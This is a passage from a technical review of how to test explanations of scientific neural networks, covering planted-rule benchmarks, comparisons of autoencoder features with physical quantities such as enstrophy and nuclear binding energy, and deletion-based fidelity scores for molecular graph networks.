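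The motifs are also a narrow sample. Standard message-passing networks can't detect rings in general, so the group chose only motifs without rings. That excludes about two thirds of the 4,860 patterns they started from, including benzene and the other aromatic systems found in many drugs. None of the 14 motifs contains an alcohol, a primary amine, a nitrile or a urea. Every motif is either present or absent, so the benchmark includes no gradual changes, such as a bond weakening as it stretches.

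The choice of architecture matters too. The group hand-built another network, with a standard type of layer, to detect molecules that contain both fluorine and a carbonyl group. No explainer averaged above 0.79 on it, and integrated gradients fell to 0.71. One reason is that this network represents both oxygen and a blank atom as a row of zeros. Blanking out the carbonyl oxygen therefore changes nothing, so integrated gradients gives the oxygen no credit, although the motif can't exist without it. It is debatable whether the explainer or the answer key is wrong.

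Combining design with training can produce more realistic networks. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) does this for small transformers, the type of network behind language models. An existing tool can translate a short program directly into a transformer's weights, but most of those weights are zero, unlike in a trained network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues instead trained 86 transformers to follow known programs step by step. During training, they replaced one component's activations with those from a different input, and penalised the network if its output didn't change as it should under the program. They also penalised any effect from components that the program didn't use.

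The resulting weights look much like those of ordinary networks. On 16 of the transformers, the search method ACDC clearly beat a rival that had seemed equally good when judged against circuits people had worked out by hand. But like the hand-set networks, these have unusually small slopes, which may be why some slope-based methods did badly. Some supposedly idle components also affected the output when their activations were set to zero instead of swapped, so the known circuits may not be entirely accurate.

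Networks with known rules can also show whether other tests of explanations work. One popular test adds pixels to a blank image, starting with those the explainer ranks highest, and gives the explainer a higher score if the network's output rises quickly. Zhang and colleagues compared this test's ranking of explainers with the true ranking. The correlation was 0.42 on a network that ignored unfamiliar colours and 0.02 on one that responded to them erratically, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs.

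### A force field as a known network

A continuous counterpart for chemistry could be a network that computes a classical force field, a formula for the energy of a set of atoms. *Symbolic Regression in Materials Science* (2022) gives several such formulas, including the Stillinger–Weber potential, originally designed for silicon. It adds up a term for every pair of atoms and a term for every triple:

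$$E=\sum_{\text{pairs}}\phi_2(r_{ij})+\sum_{\text{triples}}\lambda\varepsilon\,g(r_{ij})\,g(r_{ik})\,(\cos\theta_{ijk}-\cos\theta_0)^2$$

The function *g* falls smoothly to zero at a cutoff distance, *θ_ijk* is the angle at atom *i*, and *λ* sets the strength of the triple terms. For silicon, cos *θ₀* is −⅓, the value for the angles in a perfect tetrahedron.

The triple terms may seem beyond a network that passes messages between two atoms at a time, but they can be rearranged. Let *u_j* be the arrow of length 1 from the central atom towards neighbour *j*, and write *g_j* for *g(r_ij)*. Then

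$$\sum_{j<k}g_jg_k\left(\cos\theta_{jk}+\tfrac13\right)^2=\tfrac12\left[\lVert T\rVert^2+\tfrac23\lVert V\rVert^2+\tfrac19S^2-\tfrac{16}{9}\sum_j g_j^2\right]$$

$$S=\sum_j g_j,\qquad V=\sum_j g_j\,u_j,\qquad T=\sum_j g_j\,u_ju_j^{\mathsf T}$$

Every sum on the right-hand side has one term per neighbour, so each neighbour can send its term as a message. The messages are scalars, along with vectors and small matrices that rotate with the molecule, much like the activations of an equivariant potential. We could therefore set the network's weights by hand, and its pair and triple energies would be known for any arrangement of atoms.

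*A2I Transformer* (2021) describes a network trained on Stillinger–Weber energies for 216 particles, with three values of *λ*. The network predicted the energies well for each value. This setup would make a good planted-rule benchmark, since a faithful explanation should give more weight to triples of particles as *λ* grows. But the network learned its own way of computing the energy, so, as with other trained networks, we can't be sure what that way is.

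The other approach fits a model that has only pair and triple terms, which can be read directly from the fitted model. *Benchmarking of Fast and Interpretable UF Machine Learning Potentials* (2026) plots the fitted pair terms for six elements. These curves describe the model exactly but do not necessarily describe nature. *Fast general two- and three-body interatomic potential* (2019) cautions that the shape of such terms also depends on the training structures and the settings of the fit.

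A hand-built force field would test explainers on smooth inputs, which the molecular motifs can't do. It would also be harder to build a pair like the two aldehyde networks, because distances vary continuously and two potentials that agree on all realistic structures must agree over a whole range of inputs. They could still differ for atoms squeezed impossibly close together, and a path that starts with every atom at the same point would pass through that region. The formula defines the energy of each pair and triple but not how to divide it among the atoms, so a fair test would score explainers on the pairs and triples.

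## Comparing internal features with known physical quantities

Physicists can calculate many properties of the flows that a billion-parameter emulator predicts, even though nobody can set its weights by hand. If a feature inside the network correlates with one of these properties, it may represent that property. The formula for the property provides ground truth about the data, so a match can show what information a feature carries, but not whether the network uses it.

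The comparison has four steps:

1. Choose a quantity that theory defines and calculate it for every input.
2. Record how strongly each feature activates on the same inputs.
3. Correlate the two, often by rank, so that only the order of the values matters.
4. Work out how high the correlations would be if no feature had anything to do with the quantity.

The last step is the hard one, because the best of thousands of chance correlations can look impressive. If a test wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated features, about 225 out of 22,528 will pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the 1% by the number of features, which keeps the chance of even one false match below 1%. Another option is to repeat the whole search many times on scrambled data, record the best correlation each time, and accept only features whose correlations exceed nearly all of these. This method accounts for similarities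 between features, but it depends on scrambling the data in the right way.

### Enstrophy in a flow emulator

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, looked for enstrophy in Walrus, a network with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 19 kinds of simulation, from astrophysics to acoustics. Enstrophy measures the total amount of spin in a fluid:

$$\mathcal{E}=\int\omega^2\,dx$$

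Here *ω* is the vorticity. The test case was shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and can roll up into vortices. A sparse autoencoder rewrote 2,816 activations from the middle of the network as 22,528 features. Walrus represents the flow as a grid of 32 by 32 patches, so Rosenfeld and Sonnewald added up each feature's activation over all the patches to get one number per time step. They then compared these numbers with the enstrophy of a reference simulation.

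The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. To estimate what chance would produce, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and took the 99th percentile of the resulting correlations, which was 0.30. About 10% of the features exceeded this threshold according to the paper's text, or 6% according to a figure caption. Either way, well over a thousand features match enstrophy, and Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that such a match does little to single out the features that matter.

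Maps of where the features activate were also hard to interpret. Some of the top features marked recognisable regions, such as one side of a channel between two layers. At time step 15, the ten features that ranked highest across all the simulations had very similar maps in two simulations with different viscosities, but the similarity had disappeared by the later snapshots. In a third simulation, even the features that ranked highest for that simulation alone showed no coherent pattern. Features often behaved completely differently from one time step to the next, including around vortices of similar shape.

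This could mean that Walrus has no stable representation of the flow's spin. Alternatively, several features may each cover part of the range of one continuous quantity, as in the tiling of a torsion angle, so that different features activate as the flow changes. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also can't rule out that the autoencoder, the choice of a single layer or the ranking method created or hid patterns.

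### Why shuffling a smooth curve is too easy a test

Enstrophy changes gradually from one time step to the next. Shuffling destroys this smoothness, so the shuffled curves rarely correlate with anything, whereas two unrelated smooth curves often correlate with each other. For example, a child's height and the age of the family car both rise every year, so their rank correlation is 1.

A common approximation shows how much this matters. If neighbouring values have a correlation of *r₁* in one series and *r₂* in the other, *n* time steps are worth only about

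$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-r_1r_2}{1+r_1r_2}$$

independent ones. The paper gives the best feature a p-value of 3×10⁻³¹, which is what a correlation of 0.85 would have with about 108 independent time steps. Suppose that *r₁* and *r₂* were both 0.95. The 108 steps would then be worth between five and six, and the typical size of a chance correlation would rise from about 0.10 to 0.43. Roughly a quarter of unrelated smooth features would exceed 0.30.

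Correcting for the number of features doesn't solve this. With 108 independent steps, the Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold to about 0.45, and the best feature would still pass easily.

This particular flow makes the problem worse. For a two-dimensional flow with periodic boundaries and nothing stirring it, the equations of motion give

$$\frac{d\mathcal{E}}{dt}=-2\nu\int|\nabla\omega|^2\,dx\le 0$$

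where *ν* is the viscosity. Enstrophy can therefore only fall. A rank correlation depends only on order, and the order of a steadily falling curve is simply time in reverse. A countdown timer would score a perfect 1. So would any feature whose total activation declines steadily, whether it follows enstrophy, kinetic energy or the gradual blurring of the dye that the fluid carries.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald ran a second ranking, apparently against the rate at which enstrophy changes. This rate need not rise or fall steadily, so it is harder to match by chance. The best correlation was 0.50, barely above the threshold of 0.48 from shuffled data. This fits the suspicion that a shared decline over time accounts for much of the first result.

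A stricter control would remove time from the comparison by taking many simulations at the same time step and checking whether ranking them by the feature gives the same order as ranking them by enstrophy. The simulations should also be matched for kinetic energy, which could otherwise confound the result. The features should be identified on one set of simulations and tested on another.

Another test is to check where a feature is active. At any moment, a feature that represents spin should be most active where the vorticity is strongest. To estimate how well the two maps would match by chance, one can shift the vorticity map sideways by a random distance. Because the boundaries are periodic, whatever leaves one side re-enters on the other, and the shifted map is exactly as smooth as the original. It would also help to repeat the search on a copy of Walrus with random weights, since the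 activity of its features may also decline over time just because the input flow becomes smoother.

### Neutrino events with matched controls

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) used several controls of this kind to examine PolarBERT, a network for the IceCube detector. IceCube is buried in Antarctic ice and records flashes of light from passing particles, which PolarBERT uses to estimate the direction a neutrino came from.

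The group split a million simulated events into separate sets for training an autoencoder with 1,024 features, checking its reconstructions, finding candidate features, confirming them and intervening on them. They set the passing thresholds before each evaluation. The known quantities included an event's brightness and the share of its light pulses flagged as "auxiliary", meaning they are more likely to be noise. They called events with very few flagged pulses "clean".

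The best feature separated bright, clean events from dim, noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.91 on the confirmation set. Because clean events also tend to differ in other ways, such as pulse count, the group compared events that were alike in pulse count, total charge, number of unflagged pulses and true direction. The AUROC fell to 0.79 under the strictest matching, which was still high enough to pass.

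Most candidates did worse. This table shows some of the candidates for clean events on the set used to find them:

| Feature | AUROC | Clean events among its strongest 1% of activations, relative to all events | Lowest AUROC after matching | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0.91 | 15.4 times as common | 0.82 | accepted |
| 1006 | 0.70 | 14.9 times | 0.70 | accepted as secondary |
| 751 | 0.63 | 6.1 times | 0.55 | rejected |
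| 946 | 0.60 | 15.2 times | 0.51 | rejected |

After matching, feature 946 performed no better than chance, even though its strongest activations look as good as those of feature 640. People often name features by inspecting only their strongest activations.

Steady trends were as common here as in Walrus. When the group sorted events into ten bins by their share of auxiliary pulses, the average activation of 329 features rose or fell almost steadily from bin to bin, but only three features in this layer qualified as representations of clean or noisy events. Another 207 features varied steadily with the vertical angle of the neutrino's path, but none passed the matching test. Researchers relying only on the correlations could have reported hundreds of physical features.

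The group also trained four autoencoders from different random starting points. A counterpart of the bright-clean feature appeared in all four and passed every control in three of them. The feature for noisy events passed every control only in the original autoencoder, so the evidence for it is weaker.

Failing to find a feature is harder to interpret. No feature in the last layer represented how deep in the ice an event occurred (the best AUROC was 0.60), but one feature in the second layer reached 0.99. Simple linear models could also recover information about an event's shape from the last layer, although no single feature there represented it. The search for enstrophy in Walrus covered one of 40 layers and tested one feature at a time, so it could have missed a good representation in another layer or one spread over many features.

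Even a well-confirmed feature may play no part in a prediction. PolarBERT passes its internal summary of an event to a small network, called a head, that outputs the direction. Removing the bright-clean feature changed the error in that direction by 0.03°, about as much as removing unrelated features, while replacing the whole summary with an average one changed the output by 56°. In a second head, trained to predict the size of the error, removing the same feature raised the prediction by about 36%, measured as one plus the error in degrees. PolarBERT therefore represents event quality but does not appear to use it to find the direction. The feature's correlation with event quality is the same whichever head is used, so it cannot show which predictions depend on the feature.

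### Substructures in chemical language models

Chemical groups are easier to check than enstrophy because a molecule either contains a nitrate group or doesn't, and software can determine which. Molecules in a database also have no time order, so a shared trend over time can't produce a match.

Besides the nitrate feature described earlier, Cohen and colleagues found one for acetylenic carbon (a carbon with a triple bond) with an F1 score of 0.93, against 0.08 for the best neuron. For cyanamide, the scores were 0.67 and 0.03. The comparison somewhat favored the features, because they picked the best of 6,144 features but the best of only 768 neurons. But having eight times as many candidates can hardly explain gaps this large.

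Comparing single features with single neurons may still exaggerate what the autoencoder adds. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) used a linear model to detect ten functional groups from either all the features or all the neurons. The features scored higher for seven of the ten, by at most 0.04 in F1. The study used a different language model and tested only common groups, but it suggests that neurons also contain the information and that the autoencoder mainly concentrates it in single features. That helps interpretation, because one feature is easier to examine than hundreds of neurons.

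Balaji and colleagues correlated each feature with a set of molecular properties, took the strongest correlation for each, and averaged these across features. In the early layers of one model, this average rose from 0.24 to 0.33 during training. Taking the strongest of many correlations inflates the average even for meaningless features, so the rise is more informative than the values themselves. The group cautions that the measure shows alignment with the properties tested, not that each feature encodes a single concept.

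Kenneth and colleagues ran the broadest search, with a library of nearly 5,000 patterns of atoms and bonds. They looked for matches in 250,000 molecules, kept those with an F1 score of at least 0.5, and tested them again on another 250,000. The second test is a good guard against multiple comparisons because a chance match in the first set would be unlikely to recur in the second.

A feature that scores 0.5 can still have the wrong name, since it gets that score if half of its activations fall outside the pattern and it misses half of the pattern's occurrences. The model seems to build larger groups from shared pieces, with separate features for C=O, C–N and C–O. The C=O and C–N features activate together in an amide, and the C=O and C–O features activate together in a carboxylic acid. A feature for one of these bonds could partly match several groups, and the search would label it with whichever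 pattern in the library fitted best.

Writing the same molecule with a different spelling gives a better check of whether a feature represents chemistry or notation, because a chemical feature should respond the same way to both spellings. Kenneth and colleagues found that unusual but correct spellings changed the model's representations more than chemical or grammatical errors did. In the early layers, most of the features that changed a lot tracked position in the string.

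Matches are less convincing when the concept is more abstract and there are fewer examples. Cohen and colleagues describe a feature that activated for just three compounds, all of which act on opioid receptors. Two are structurally similar, but the third is not. The largest fragment they all share also occurs in 247 other molecules that don't activate the feature, so shared structure doesn't fully explain the match. But drugs have many known targets, and with 6,144 features to look through, a few small groups of compounds can be expected to share a target by chance. Testing more opioid compounds that the autoencoder had not seen would show whether the match is a coincidence.

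### A helix in a model of atomic nuclei

Nuclear physics has a formula to compare with the whole shape of a representation. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 nuclei from the number of protons *Z* and neutrons *N*. One of these properties is the binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. Physicists have approximated it since 1935 with the semi-empirical mass formula:

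$$E_B=a_VA-a_SA^{2/3}-a_C\frac{Z^2-Z}{A^{1/3}}-a_A\frac{(N-Z)^2}{A}+\delta(N,Z)$$

where *A* = *N* + *Z*. The terms describe the nucleus's volume, its surface, the repulsion between protons, the penalty for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons, and a bonus or penalty that depends on whether *N* and *Z* are even or odd.

The network represents each possible value of *N* and *Z* as a list of numbers. Kitouni and colleagues reduced these lists to their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. In three dimensions, the values lay in order along a helix. Stretching the helix raised all the predicted energies, much as the volume term does. Widening it made the energy drop more sharply away from the most stable nuclei, much as the term for unequal *N* and *Z* does.

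As with enstrophy, smooth data can create such patterns by accident. Principal components of smoothly varying data often look like waves even when nothing in the data oscillates, and plotting several of these waves together produces elegant curves. Kitouni and colleagues discuss these "phantom oscillations" and argue that the patterns they found are too rich to be an artefact. A true helix can also be distinguished from phantom waves because it needs two components with the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, whereas phantom waves have a different frequency in each component. The group found that a helix fitted the data well, although they fitted it to the part of the data that looked most like a helix.

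Their comparisons between networks are more persuasive. The helix appeared only in networks that predicted binding energy, although networks trained on other properties received the same smoothly ordered numbers. A similar helix appeared when the group trained a network on energies calculated from the mass formula instead of measured ones. This amounts to a planted-rule test, and it links the helix to something in the formula.

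The group also used cosine similarity to compare the components of a later layer with individual terms of the theory. One component resembled the volume term and another the even–odd term. A third had a staircase pattern that no term of the mass formula predicts. It closely resembled the correction from the nuclear shell model, in which nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons are especially stable. Steps at particular numbers are much less likely to appear by chance than a smooth rise. But the researchers had many components and several terms to choose from, and they judged the matches partly by eye. They didn't report how similar the best match would be for scrambled components.

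### Pairs and triples in coarse-grained potentials

Multiple comparisons matter less when researchers use theory to choose the quantity in advance. Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025), in *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, studied potentials that replace each molecule of methane or water with a single bead. They traced the predicted energy back through the network's layers and scored every path along which beads had passed messages. Adding the scores of all paths that involve the same two beads gives that pair's contribution, and the same method works for triples.

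Chemists expect pairs of molecules to be nearly enough to describe methane, because its molecules attract each other weakly and in no particular direction. Water molecules form hydrogen bonds at preferred angles, which take at least three molecules to describe. The scores matched these expectations, with triples contributing almost nothing in methane but a good deal in water. Two different network designs gave similar results.

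Agreement between the two designs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same explainer produced both sets of scores and could have distorted both in the same way. As a check that didn't depend on the explainer, the group fitted a simple potential containing only pair terms. It reproduced the structure of liquid methane but got the distribution of angles in water wrong. Triples are therefore necessary for water at this resolution.

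The method also exposed an unexpected flaw in one of the methane networks, because the explanation it gave contradicted known physics. A few triples had a stabilising effect when two beads were only 0.315 nanometres apart, a distance at which they should mainly repel each other. The training data contained very few such arrangements, and the other network showed no such effect. Simulations with the faulty network looked normal, probably because the repulsion between pairs was ten times stronger than the stabilising effect.

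For a small protein, NTL9, the group changed one amino acid at a time in the model. Two replacements, at positions that laboratory experiments had shown to be important for stability, weakened the contacts that hold the folded protein together, as expected. But a model that treated every change as harmful would also have passed, so the test needs some mutations that are known to be harmless. The scores don't add up exactly to the predicted energy, so they have no energy units and can be compared with theory in sign and pattern but not in size.

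### Features that match nothing

All these comparisons start from quantities that scientists already know, so they can't show by themselves that a feature represents something new. A feature that matches no known quantity might be noise, a by-product of the autoencoder, a mixture of familiar concepts or a discovery.

Kenneth and colleagues found features that activate on almost everything except one kind of atom, such as carbon. These might help the model pick out the other elements, or they might exist only because the autoencoder was too small. In PolarBERT, the direction head was most sensitive to a single direction in the summary, which accounted for 98% of its total sensitivity and reappeared in separate data. This direction matched none of the physical quantities tested. It can't be noise, since changing it changes the output. But it isn't a simple hidden variable, because it explained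 none of the head's sensitivity for the typical event, and a minority of very sensitive events dominated the total.

Bonneau and colleagues chose well-studied systems to validate their method, and they see unknown systems as the next step. Chemists similarly calibrate instruments by measuring standard samples first. If a method can't find hydrogen bonding in water, there is little reason to trust its results for a liquid nobody understands.

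The argument is sound, but testing a method on known concepts measures only how often it finds something that is there, not how often it finds something that isn't. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unmatched features represent real, undiscovered quantities, and a method detects 80% of the real ones but also accepts 5% of the rest. It will accept 8 real features and about 50 false ones, so only about one in seven of its discoveries will be real. If it accepts only 0.1% of the rest, about eight in nine will be real. The method recovers the same number of known concepts in both cases, so only controls such as matched events, scrambled data and untrained networks can tell them apart.

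The known concepts also have to resemble the unknown ones. Success with nitrate groups is weak evidence that an autoencoder would isolate a quantity that varies smoothly. Interpreting unknown features seems justified once the same procedure, with the same pass criteria, has found known quantities of a similar kind and rejected controls that contain nothing to find. Work on Walrus has not yet met this standard. Every shear flow has enstrophy, but nobody has yet located it in the network with confidence, so a Walrus feature that matches no known quantity can't be read as new physics.

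Researchers could also simulate a discovery by hiding something they already know. If Kitouni and colleagues had known only the mass formula, the staircase component would have matched nothing they knew. A fair test would mix the network's components with components from networks trained on the mass formula alone, then ask physicists or a search program working without the shell model which ones deserve a closer look. If they picked the staircase component, that would be evidence that the method can find a concept before anyone has named it.

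## Tests that use only the model: deletion, repetition and steering

Researchers can also test an explanation by experimenting on the network itself. They can delete the highlighted part of the input, repeat the analysis with another method or another network, or change the internal activations and watch the output. These tests check whether the explanation is true of the model, so researchers can use them without a known quantity for comparison.

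### Two fidelity scores

Suppose that an explainer highlights a part *S* of a molecule *G*, and *f* is the network's output. Deletion tests usually calculate two fidelity scores:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+=f(G)-f(G\text{ without }S),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_-=f(G)-f(S)$$

Fid₊ is large if the prediction needs *S*, and Fid₋ is small if *S* alone is enough to produce the prediction. A good explanation should therefore have a high Fid₊ and a low Fid₋. In the literature, "sufficiency" can refer to either measure. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) use it for Fid₋ in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, while *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) uses it for Fid₊.

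Take nitrobenzene, a ring of six carbons with a nitro group attached, and a network that predicts whether compounds cause mutations. The numbers here are invented. The network gives nitrobenzene a probability of 0.90, the ring without the nitro group 0.20 and the nitro group without the ring 0.60. An explainer that highlights the nitro group gets

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+=0.90-0.20=0.70,\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_-=0.90-0.60=0.30$$

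An explainer that highlights the ring gets the same two numbers the other way round, so the nitro group is the better explanation.

Suppose that adding a second nitro group to the ring raises the prediction to 0.95. Deleting either group leaves nitrobenzene, at 0.90, so each group has a Fid₊ of only 0.05, although the network relies heavily on nitro groups. Keeping either group with the ring also preserves most of the prediction. *MPGE* points out that preserving the prediction doesn't single out one explanation.

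The scores also don't account for the size of the explanation. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that highlighting the whole molecule gives trivially optimal scores, so a fair comparison needs explanations of similar size. The comparison also needs to use a single network, because the scores become unreliable across networks with different output scales, according to *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*.

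### Molecules the network has never seen

The example's weak point is the value of 0.60 for a nitro group on its own. The network was trained on whole molecules, so its training did not determine what it should predict for three atoms. A model can give almost any output for an off-distribution input, which is one unlike anything it was trained on.

Many deletions also produce impossible molecules. If the software removes the nitro group without adding a hydrogen, one ring carbon has too few bonds. Deleting an atom from the middle of a chain leaves two disconnected pieces. If the prediction changes, it may be because the deleted part was important or because the remaining structure is strange.

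Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, found signs of the second cause in a network trained on MUTAG, a set of compounds labelled for mutagenicity. The network's representations of fragments that explain toxicity lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and it classified the fragments as non-toxic. Amara and colleagues also scored explanations of known quality by how well the highlighted part alone preserves the prediction. On graphs made from images of digits, a deliberately reversed answer key scored best by far. On a set of artificial graphs, random explanations did best. These results don't show whether the networks had ignored the intended patterns or merely responded oddly to fragments.

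Even "deleting a bond" has more than one meaning. Suppose a network averages the messages an atom receives from its three neighbours, and the messages are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is 0.5. If we remove the first bond from the graph, the network averages the other two messages and gets 0.3. If we keep the bond but set its message to zero, the network still divides by three and gets 0.2. If the network added the messages instead, both kinds of deletion would give 0.6.

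To test how much this matters, Di Mauro and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank bonds and other connections under each meaning of deletion, then scored both rankings under both meanings. For networks that add their messages, the two kinds of deletion gave the same outputs to within 0.00001 on all nine datasets. For networks that rescale messages or use attention, there were 11 usable combinations of network and dataset. In 10 of these, how the two rankings compared depended on the kind of deletion used for scoring. In nine, each ranking did better when scored with the kind of deletion used to produce it. An explainer can therefore score higher in a fidelity comparison because it uses the same definition of deletion as the evaluator. Neither definition is correct in general, so the group recommends reporting which was used and trying both if the scientific question doesn't determine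 the choice.

### Retraining after removal

One remedy is to make the reduced inputs familiar to the network. GInX-Eval removes the top-ranked tenth of the connections from every graph, trains the network further on the reduced graphs, and measures its accuracy on reduced test graphs. It then repeats this for larger fractions. If accuracy falls even after the extra training, the removed connections carried information that the network can't get from the rest of the graph.

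Amara and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial graphs with planted patterns. When they removed only irrelevant connections, the original network became less accurate, which must have been a reaction to unfamiliar inputs. After further training, removing the same connections didn't reduce accuracy.

By this test, integrated gradients and several other popular explainers picked out less informative connections than random selection did. This contradicts the ordinary fidelity scores in the same study, which had favoured gradient-based methods over GNNExplainer. However, removing the connections in the answer key usually did about as much damage as removing random ones, with a clear difference on only one dataset, which concerns benzene rings. Amara and colleagues explain that a random selection includes a few of the right connections, and that losing even a few can spoil a pattern.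 When the right connections score hardly better than random ones, an explainer's poor score is weak evidence against it.

The method requires a lot of computation. Testing 12 explainers at nine levels of removal takes 108 rounds of training for each network and dataset, and the group proposes the method for occasional validation rather than routine use. A more basic problem is that retraining changes the network. Suppose that nitro groups always occur together with chlorine in the training molecules, and that the original network uses only the nitro groups. After their removal, the retrained network can learn to use chlorine and stay accurate. The test would then rate the nitro groups as unimportant because chlorine provides the same information, even though the original network relied on the nitro groups.

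### Smaller deletions and realistic replacements

Robust fidelity, the remedy of Zheng and colleagues, makes the deletions smaller without changing the network, so the altered molecules stay close to real ones. For Fid₊, it deletes each highlighted bond with a probability of, say, 10%, and averages the result over many random draws. For Fid₋, it keeps the highlighted part and 90% of everything else.

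Zheng and colleagues tested ordinary Fid₊ and its robust version on explanations known to be correct, which they damaged by different amounts. A good score should fall steadily as the damage grows, giving a rank correlation of −1 between score and damage. For one kind of network trained on MUTAG, the correlation was −0.19 with ordinary Fid₊ and −1.00 with the robust version. The robust version reached −0.99 or lower in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset. In the eighth it was +1.00, so the score rose as the explanations got worse. They suspect that this network was poorly suited to its task.

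These correlations measure agreement with the planted or presumed cause of the label, so the networks must have learned that cause for the correlations to show that robust fidelity tracks faithfulness. The method also has trouble with small explanations. The answer key for MUTAG marks only the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group. With a deletion probability of 10%, both bonds survive in 81% of the draws, and those draws don't test the group. Only about 10 of 50 draws delete either bond, and each of those leaves a loose oxygen atom in the graph.

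Replacing the highlighted fragment instead of deleting it avoids broken molecules. In *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues (2025) replace the fragment with each of several others and compare the original prediction with the average for the new molecules. One version uses fragments that occur in the same chemical surroundings in the ChEMBL database. Another generates them with a neural network, which sometimes produces molecules that are invalid or impossible to make.

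They tested whether the replacement hides the original fragment. They took pairs of molecules that share a substructure but have very different predicted solubilities, and masked everything the two don't share. Perfect masking would make the two predictions identical. The common alternative sets the descriptions of the masked atoms to zero but leaves the bonds in place, so the network can still respond to the fragment's shape.

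| Points where the masked part joins the rest | Difference between predictions, no masking | Atom descriptions set to zero | ChEMBL fragments swapped in | Pairs with valid replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.81 | 2.08 | 1.68 | 88% |
| Several | 2.52 | 1.60 | 1.32 | 53% |
| One or more | 2.91 | 1.80 | 1.72 | 65% |

Swapping works better than zeroing, but a large difference remains. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the swapping averages leave out pairs for which the method found no valid replacement, and these could well be the harder ones. For fragments with several attachment points, the averages leave out nearly half the pairs.

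Replacing a group instead of deleting it also changes the question, as choosing a new baseline does for integrated gradients. Deletion compares a nitro group with nothing, while replacement compares it with the groups that usually occupy such a position. The second comparison is closer to what a medicinal chemist wants to know, but the answer depends on the collection of fragments from which the replacements are drawn. If most of them also raise the predicted toxicity, the nitro group will appear unimportant.

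Musiał and colleagues built a network that can be tested without altering its input. It predicts a property as a sum of contributions from fragments, so they can leave out a contribution without deleting any atoms. This avoids the off-distribution inputs that masking atoms creates, but it works only for networks designed this way. The group doesn't consider fidelity the most informative measure, and partly for that reason they added a study with expert chemists, which tests plausibility and usefulness rather than faithfulness.

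### Agreement between explainers

Another common check is to run several explainers and trust whatever they agree on. In *Comparative Analysis of Model-Agnostic Explanation Methods in Materials Science*, Przybyłowska, Neubauer and colleagues compared six explainers on models that predict molecular properties from fingerprints. The explainers ranked the fragments so differently that the choice of explainer could change the scientific interpretation. The group had found the same with five explainers in an earlier conference paper of the same title. SHAP, a general-purpose method, did well in the later comparison, while counterfactual methods designed for chemistry often missed important features.

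Different ways of calculating the same quantity can also disagree. *Comparing explanations of molecular machine learning models generated with different methods* examined highly accurate predictions of whether compounds act on particular targets. Shapley values from a general method and from one designed for the type of model being explained had distinctly different distributions.

Przybyłowska and colleagues suggest merging the rankings, which they describe as a well-balanced compromise. Merging helps if the explainers make independent mistakes. Suppose that explainer *k* gives an atom the score

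$$s_k=t+b+e_k$$

where *t* is the correct value (if there is one), *b* is an error that all the explainers share, and *e_k* is an error of its own. Averaging many explainers shrinks the effect of *e_k* but leaves *b* untouched. Worse, the difference between two explainers is *e₁* − *e₂*, which doesn't contain *b*, so no amount of comparing them can reveal it.

Different explainers can easily make the same errors. All explainers that delete atoms run the network on impossible molecules, and all those that use a zero baseline give a score of zero to an input that equals zero. On the hand-built WOMBAT networks, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both did no better than chance on nearly every motif, so anyone who relied on their agreement would have been misled.

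Disagreement isn't proof of error either, especially when the explanations come from different models. Suppose that every molecule in a dataset has either both a fluorine and a carbonyl group or neither. Let *a* be 1 if fluorine is present and *b* be 1 if the carbonyl is present, and consider three networks:

$$f_1=a,\qquad f_2=b,\qquad f_3=\tfrac12(a+b)$$

The three networks make the same predictions for every molecule in the dataset. When the baseline is a molecule with neither group, a faithful explainer gives fluorine all the credit in the first network, none in the second and half in the third. Each explanation is true of its model, but at most one matches the rule behind the labels, and the dataset can't show which. *Diverse Explanations From Data-Driven and Domain-Driven Perspectives in the Physical Sciences* (2024) also finds that explanations vary with the choice of model, the explainer,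 the level of detail and the needs of whoever asked.

Repeating an analysis on several accurate networks is still worthwhile. If their explanations differ, a chemist knows that the data do not answer the question and that testing a molecule with only one of the two groups would help.

### Four potentials, four sets of features

Universal machine-learned potentials, which cover most of the periodic table, show the same thing inside real models. Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, examined four of them: MACE-MP-0b3, PET-MAD, DPA-3.1 and UMA-S-1P1. Each turns the surroundings of an atom into between 128 and 512 numbers, from which it predicts the energy. The group asked how well the numbers *x* of one potential could reproduce the numbers *x′* of another:

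$$\text{error}=\min_P\sqrt{\text{average of }\lVert x'-Px\rVert^2}$$

They fitted the matrix *P* on most of the atoms in a very varied dataset and measured the error on 1,000 others. An error of 0 means that a single matrix can extract all the second potential's information from the first, and an error of about 1 means that it can extract none.

The average error was 0.66, which leaves roughly 44% of the variance unexplained, since the numbers are scaled to a total variance of 1. Fitting a separate matrix for each small neighbourhood of similar atoms, which allows for curved relationships, reduced the error to 0.37, or about 14% of the variance unexplained. The potentials therefore share a good deal of information but organise it differently, although their accuracy is comparable.

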